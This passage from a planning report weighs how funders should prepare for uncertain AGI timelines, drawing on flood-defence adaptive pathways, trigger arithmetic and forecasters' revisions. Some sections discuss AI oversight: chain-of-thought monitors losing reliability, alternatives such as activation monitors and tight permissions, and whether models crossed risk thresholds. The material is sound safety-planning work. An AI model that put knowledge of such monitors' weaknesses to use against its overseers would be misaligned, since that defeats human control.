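Measures that both sides of the timelines dispute support can go ahead before the dispute is settled. In late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint statement with three of the people behind *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, which Asterisk published as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033 for "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything people can, but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

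All five nevertheless wanted more research on alignment, including interpretability and readable reasoning. They agreed that nobody should rely on alignment alone, that current AI should not control critical systems, and that rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic. They supported independent audits during and after training, stronger protection for whistleblowers, legal safe harbours for outside researchers and more technical expertise in government. Most of this list matches the investments that do well in the table. It leaves out compute thresholds and treaties, which the two sides would probably have argued about.

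The agreement is real but limited. Neither side had to say how much it would spend on any measure, and they support alignment research for different reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it helpful alongside other controls. The *AI 2027* team considers it essential because it expects the other controls to fail once AI greatly surpasses people. The two sides would divide the same budget very differently.

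Rivals who agree can also share the same mistake. All five expected AI to still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are hard to reconcile with that, even allowing for the human guidance behind some of them. Agreement also doesn't lead to action by itself. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan complained that the federal government had done nothing concrete even on transparency, audits and safe harbours, which both camps wanted.

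### What over-preparation costs

Preparing for AGI takes the least money away from present problems when it funds resilience, since a hospital that resists AI-assisted attacks also resists ordinary ones. It takes the most when it funds work that has no use until AGI exists. A funder can divert less by preferring projects that someone can use now, although that would rule out most theoretical work.

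Regulating too early can do harm that is harder to reverse. Kapoor and Narayanan note that the American government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed compulsory backdoors and criminally investigated a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Shah and colleagues make a similar point about airlines, where deregulation brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe. A rule that kept capable AI models from the public could also keep them from people trying to find flaws in a power grid before an attacker does.

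The earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), argues that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters worse. The later essay gives planners a more useful guide, which is to assess a measure by how far it restricts people on the basis of harms that haven't happened, burdens companies for what others do with their products, and bypasses normal lawmaking. A disclosure law scores low on all three, while requiring a licence for every new model by emergency order would score high.

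On 12 June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Officials can impose a restriction like this in a day, so they don't need to have it in force years ahead, but they do need to already have staff who can judge whether it is justified. That is a reason to build expertise before writing strict rules, though leaving everything voluntary would put a company that slows down for safety at a disadvantage to competitors that carry on.

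Regulation can also favour incumbents. If a full audit costs $5 million, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company with revenue of $10 billion and 10% for one with $50 million. Sarma and colleagues worry that such costs, together with barriers to open-source development, would concentrate power in a few large companies. Exempting small developers would solve most of the problem, but the exemption would also cover a start-up with an entirely new route to AGI, which is the developer that matters most in some versions of the middle future. Free or subsidised evaluation for small companies would cost the public more but would leave no such gap.

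General safety work that seems prudent under every forecast may still not be enough under any of them. In the Delphi study, experts estimated that even with "pragmatic" and cost-effective mitigations, all 24 risks had a more than 5% chance of catastrophe by 2030, and five had a more than 10% chance.

The case for general work is sensitive to timing. In the illustrative choice between three programmes, general capacity scored 60 points in the early future. If half of its projects matured too late and it scored only 30, the specialised programme would have the highest expected value at all of the panel's forecasts, from 38% to 64%. A funder who wants general capacity to help in the early future should therefore ask each applicant what will be working by mid-2028, and pay separately for monitors, alignment research and other work on existing models.

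## Revising the plan as evidence arrives

A funder who commits money in 2027 will see several new generations of models before the projects finish. Some of what those models do will be evidence about whether the early, middle or late future is coming. Engineers who plan flood defences have a similar problem, because they must build for a sea level that nobody can forecast. They have developed an orderly method for revising their plans.

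*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out the method and applies it to the Rhine delta. The planner starts now on the actions needed in the near term and lists others that could follow. Every action has a "sell-by date", after which it no longer meets its objective. A rough estimate of that date is enough, such as 40 to 60 years from now. A pathway is a sequence of actions in which each takes over before the previous one expires. The planner also chooses signposts, which are measurements to track, and triggers. In this report, a trigger is an observation, named in advance, that prompts a review of the plan. Haasnoot and colleagues use the word more strictly, for a condition that sets off an action chosen beforehand.

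Reading a model's written reasoning is becoming less reliable and will be useful only for a limited time. It could be replaced by monitors that read the model's internal activity, or by tight permissions that work regardless of the model's reasoning. The funder can pay for a small team on each now and decide later which to expand. The best signposts for revising the plan come from the assumptions it can't work without, such as that the leading models still reason in words.

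### Working back from the date of need

*Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) finds the latest safe moment for a decision by subtracting the lead time from the sell-by date. The lead time is how long the next action takes to study, prepare and carry out, and people tend to underestimate it. London needs an upgraded or new Thames Barrier by 2070, and the Environment Agency moved the deadline for choosing one from 2050 to 2040 to leave enough time for planning and approval (*Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*). The agency also raised the planning time for defences downstream of the barrier from 5 years to between 10 and 15.

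AI indicators often grow exponentially, which makes the gap between trigger and event much larger than people expect:

trigger value = critical value / 2^(lead time / doubling time)

Suppose that new monitors must be in place before AI reaches 80% reliability on tasks that take a human expert 160 hours, about a working month. The table gives the task length at which the funder has to act.

| Doubling time of task length | Lead time 6 months | Lead time 18 months | Lead time 30 months |
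|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 40 hours | 2.5 hours | 9 minutes |
| 4 months | 57 hours | 7.1 hours | 53 minutes |
| 7 months | 88 hours | 27 hours | 8.2 hours |

If the work takes 18 months and task length doubles every four months, the trigger has to be about seven hours, a twentieth of the critical value. A funder who reviews the evidence only once a year may notice a year late, which lengthens the lead time from 18 months to 30. If the funder has already hired the core team and agreed access with developers, the remaining work might take only six months, and the trigger can be set at 57 hours, when the evidence will be clearer.

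The doubling time is uncertain too. *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, a paper about the Thames, includes a diagram with one decision point based on the best estimate and an earlier one that allows for error. A funder who thinks the doubling time could be anywhere from three to seven months and would much rather be early than late should use the top row.

Three of the nine values in the table are below the 3 hours and 6 minutes that METR reported in May, so those triggers have already passed. When AGI may arrive within the lead time, no signal can help, and the funder has to start without one, shorten the work, or settle for something cruder that takes days, such as cutting an AI system's permissions. In the earlier illustration, where AGI is equally likely to arrive at any moment from 2027 to 2035, waiting a year for better evidence cuts the chance of being ready in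 time from 83% to 72% for an 18-month project and from 44% to 33% for a five-year project.

### Observations that would separate the camps

A signpost is useful when the camps expect different results. Patel's November discussion ended with predictions for 2027. Ege Erdil, who doubts that AI will soon drive runaway progress in AI research, predicted that AI would be able to beat any video game on Steam, the online games store. Daniel Kokotajlo expects superintelligence next year, so he must expect this too. If it happens, it will do little to show which of them is right.

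Each camp's arguments imply the predictions below. A planner should ask the panellists to correct them and assign probabilities to them before any results arrive.

| Observation | If scaling is enough | If AGI needs a new method | How the losing side could explain it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar tasks | New models do well on new tests from the first day | Scores start low on every new test and rise once developers train for it | "The test was unfair", or "the model had seen similar tasks" |
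| Length of autonomous work | Models finish month-long projects that no software can grade | Gains continue only where software can check the answer | "Too few long tasks to tell", or "a long project is just many short ones" |
| AI's share of AI research | The share rises and progress speeds up with it | AI writes code and runs experiments, but people still supply the ideas | "Chips were the bottleneck", or "the company marked its own work" |
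| Returns to the largest training runs | A tenfold larger run brings the usual gain in real work | Text prediction improves but real work hardly does | "The run went wrong", or "other techniques produced the gain" |
| Source of the gains | Today's designs, made larger, account for most of them | The best system depends on a part that today's models lack | "That change was only incremental", or "that change was fundamental" |

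Unfamiliar tasks are the most direct test, but they don't stay unfamiliar. According to Sarma and colleagues, GPT-4 could guess a missing answer option 57% of the time on a well-known exam benchmark, which suggests that it had seen the questions in training. Their report also shows how quickly results on such tests go out of date. Its table of indicators lists models as well below expert level on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2, but an earlier chapter gives a February score of about 85%. Planners should fund new tests that are kept secret until the day of use, and count only the first attempt.

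The length of the tasks an AI can complete is easier to track, but it may become less meaningful as tasks get longer. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, argues in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) that a month-long software project may be little more than a collection of shorter tasks. If so, an AI that can reliably do 80 hours of work could run a project of almost any size by dividing it among copies of itself. Believers in scaling would count that as success. Sceptics could reply that the project required no new ideas, so a better test would be a project that nobody knows how to divide up beforehand.

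The best-known figure for AI's share of AI research comes from Anthropic. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that in August Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, and did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July records. Claude investigated how people and AI had carried them out, and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation. The rise is too large to dismiss, but the measurement is weak because a Claude model graded Claude's contribution.

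An 11-week outside examination of Anthropic by METR gives a more modest picture. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and that METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't easily check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

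METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. This may not support the view that scale is not enough, because scaling as defined here includes incremental changes, and better training recipes may be no more than that. A cleaner test would be to train a 2026 design with the compute of 2028 and see how much of the gap to the newest model it closes. Only a developer could afford the experiment, but auditors could ask for it.

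The same difficulty applies to the largest training runs. A company that spends $10 billion on a run will also use every improvement it has found since the last one, so a good result won't show how much of the gain came from the extra spending. A disappointing result would be more informative if two or three companies got it, because they are unlikely to have all made the same mistake.

How far a result should move the planner's forecast depends on how much more likely the result is in one future than in the others. Suppose the planner starts from the illustrative panel's equal-weight forecast of 38% for the early future. A result with a 90% chance if that future is coming and a 30% chance otherwise is three times as likely in the early future, and raises the forecast to 65%. If sceptics then persuade the planner that they had always put the chance at 75%, not 30%, without the early future,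 the forecast rises only to 42%. In the earlier choice between three programmes, the specialised programme is the better choice at 65% and general capacity is better at 42%, so accepting the sceptics' excuse would change the decision. Before the test, each camp should therefore list the excuses it would accept, and the planner can rewrite the question to rule them out.

Cotra's forecasts of January 2026 are a good model. In Planned Obsolescence, she listed five tasks that she thought AI would probably manage by the end of the year, such as organising a birthday party for about 20 guests, and five that it probably wouldn't, with about 80% confidence in each. One of the tasks she thought AI probably wouldn't manage was writing, from scratch, a paper fit for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. The Navier–Stokes proof met that description in September, and her written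 forecast makes it clear that she hadn't expected it.

### When a milestone passes and nobody acts

Sarma and colleagues recommend explicit triggers for reassessing a plan but warn against treating them as "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has passed professional exams, outgrown benchmarks built to last for years and reached consumers very quickly, and policy didn't change dramatically after any of these milestones. They argue that a threshold is hard to specify in advance, that people dispute its importance once AI reaches it, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw.

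For example, they suggest that planners who expect AGI late should revise their assumptions once AI has "substantially automated" more than half of AI research. By Anthropic's measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, so the threshold had not been reached. But Claude was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of it, and someone who counted that as substantial automation would say the threshold had been reached.

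There is still a good case for binding commitments, because the record that makes RAND cautious also shows that people who have promised nothing can always find a reason to wait for the next result. A commitment can set the decision process while leaving the response open. For example, a funder could set aside 20% of its budget and name three outside judges. If they rule that the trigger has fired, the board must meet within 30 days, and the money goes to the prepared option unless a majority votes against it and publishes its reasons.

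The judges matter most when acting on a trigger would hurt the organisation. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Reasonable people could disagree about that, so the company shouldn't make the final decision. Strict commitments may also discourage measurement. Sarma and colleagues expect companies to be reluctant to develop or share measures that could bring regulation, so a commitment that depends on a number should also require the organisation to keep measuring it.

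Planners also benefit from signposts that people will believe. Haasnoot and colleagues distinguish measurements of outside forces, such as river flow, from measurements of how well the plan is working, such as flood damage. Outside forces usually give earlier warning, but the plan's results are more convincing. For AI, the share of research done by AI is an early signpost. Attacks by AI agents on real systems are convincing but may come too late. A planner can use early signposts to begin preparations and convincing ones to win support for expensive action. The list of signposts should be short, since *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies* includes parsimony among its criteria.

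A review doesn't have to change the plan. When Dutch planners saw signs that the sea might rise faster than their scenarios assumed, they commissioned more research but did not change the building schedule.

### How forecasters have changed their minds

The largest set of before-and-after forecasts comes from LEAP. Forecasting Research asked its panel in summer 2025, and again in April and May 2026, how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. Panelists answered on a ten-level scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most participants (74%) stayed within one point of their first forecast, while 15% moved up by more than a point and 11% moved down by more than a point.

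Most people's views changed little during a fast year for AI, and those who did move were almost evenly split. That could reflect steady judgement or reluctance to admit a mistake, and we can't tell which from the averages. The second survey also ended before the mathematical results of the summer and autumn. The question was about impact, so the answers don't show whether anyone had changed their mind about scaling.

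Kokotajlo has changed his dates more often, and in both directions. In January, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that he and his co-authors had moved their date for autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s. "Things seem to be going somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario," he wrote. Three months later, AI Futures' *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his own median from late 2029 to mid-2028 for the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI ones. In November he told Patel that full automation of AI research, a harder milestone, was slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027.

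Some of the spring revision came from data. New models had kept up the fast trend in task length, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. But he also made a judgement based on one release, Claude Opus 4.6, which impressed him enough that he lowered the task length that automated coding would require from three years to one. That judgement may be right, but with a four-month doubling time, it alone brings the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of the total shift.

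In its next update, the group looked for other evidence. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was doubling programmers' speed, that the gain was doubling every five months, and that full automation would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain would have to double a little over four times to reach that level, which would take about 21 months. Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would shorten this to 15 months. AI Futures found it encouraging that this method gave similar dates to two others, one based on revenue and one on task length. However, the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. Their dates now also assume that only technical limits slow progress, so a planner can't treat them as unconditional forecasts.

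The RAND team thinks it makes little operational difference whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030. That may be true for a government building institutions over a decade, but a funder of 18-month projects would see two finished in succession if AGI arrives in 2030 and none if it arrives in 2027.

Cotra's revision was the fastest. On 14 January, she forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would have an even chance of completing software tasks that take people 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. In February, METR estimated that Opus 4.6 could already handle tasks of about 12 hours, though the measurement was very uncertain, with a 95% range from 5 to 66 hours. Cotra raised her estimate to more than 100 hours. Starting from 12 hours, doubling every four months gives about 68 hours after ten months, and doubling every three months gives about 120. Her new figure therefore relied on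 very fast growth, or on evidence outside the test, such as AI agents that had written a web browser. She was surely right that 24 hours was too low, and her original range had been too narrow.

Patel's change of mind is the most relevant to scaling, because he had been sceptical for reasons he still holds. Early this year he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. His two main reasons are the speed of progress in mathematics and the evidence that AI is already speeding up research inside AI companies. For example, OpenAI reported that its heaviest internal users went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to more than $7,000 worth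 over the summer. Patel thinks AI research suits current models even better than mathematics does, because developers care whether a change makes training work better and seldom need a theory of why. He adds that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, mostly combined existing ideas.

Toby Ord reads the mathematical results differently, pointing out that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without that ability. Both statements are true, and he and Ord disagree only on whether AI research needs that ability. Patel still thinks models lack basic learning abilities, but now thinks this matters less. A planner whose panel includes someone who has shifted like this should ask what result in 2027 would return them to their earlier forecast. If they can't name such a result, the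 new forecast deserves less weight than the effort behind it suggests.

### How often to ask again

A forecaster who reacts correctly to evidence can't know in advance which way the next revision will go. If a panel moves its dates earlier after every release, it should have expected this and moved them already. The total amount of revision should also be limited. If the current probability is p, the squares of all the changes until the answer is known should add up, on average, to p(1 − p). For a forecast of 38%, that is 0.236, or about 24 moves of ten points each. On a question that takes nine years to resolve, a panel that moved by ten points with each month's new model would reach that total in two years.

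Forecasters sometimes revise their views without new evidence. One commenter on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) stated a position between those of Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland, then re-examined the numbers and withdrew it, admitting that their own views weren't stable on reflection. The planner can measure this instability by asking a few panellists the same question twice in a fortnight without major AI news. A change in forecasts after a release means little unless it is larger than the difference between those two sets of answers.

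New evidence won't always make the forecast more certain. If progress disappoints, the range of years in which AGI could arrive would widen.

The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* describes reviewing the Thames plan's indicators every five years but updating the whole plan only every ten. An AI safety plan needs much more frequent reviews, and Sarma and colleagues think that even annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI comes in the late 2020s. A reasonable schedule is to check the signposts every month, ask the target question again every six months or when a trigger fires, and score the panel on new seeds once a year. Evidence of a dangerous ability needs review before the next monthly check, but launch-day scores can wait until then.

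The planner should keep the old weights when comparing one round with the next. Replacing four seeds moved the illustrative panel's forecast from 64% to 40%, so if the planner updates the weights and the forecasts together, a change in scoring will look like new evidence about AI. The comparison should also include only people who answered both times, because a few departures from a small panel can move the average as much as a year of events. The signposts will need replacing as models surpass them, and the planner should run the old and new versions side by side for at least one round before dropping the old one.
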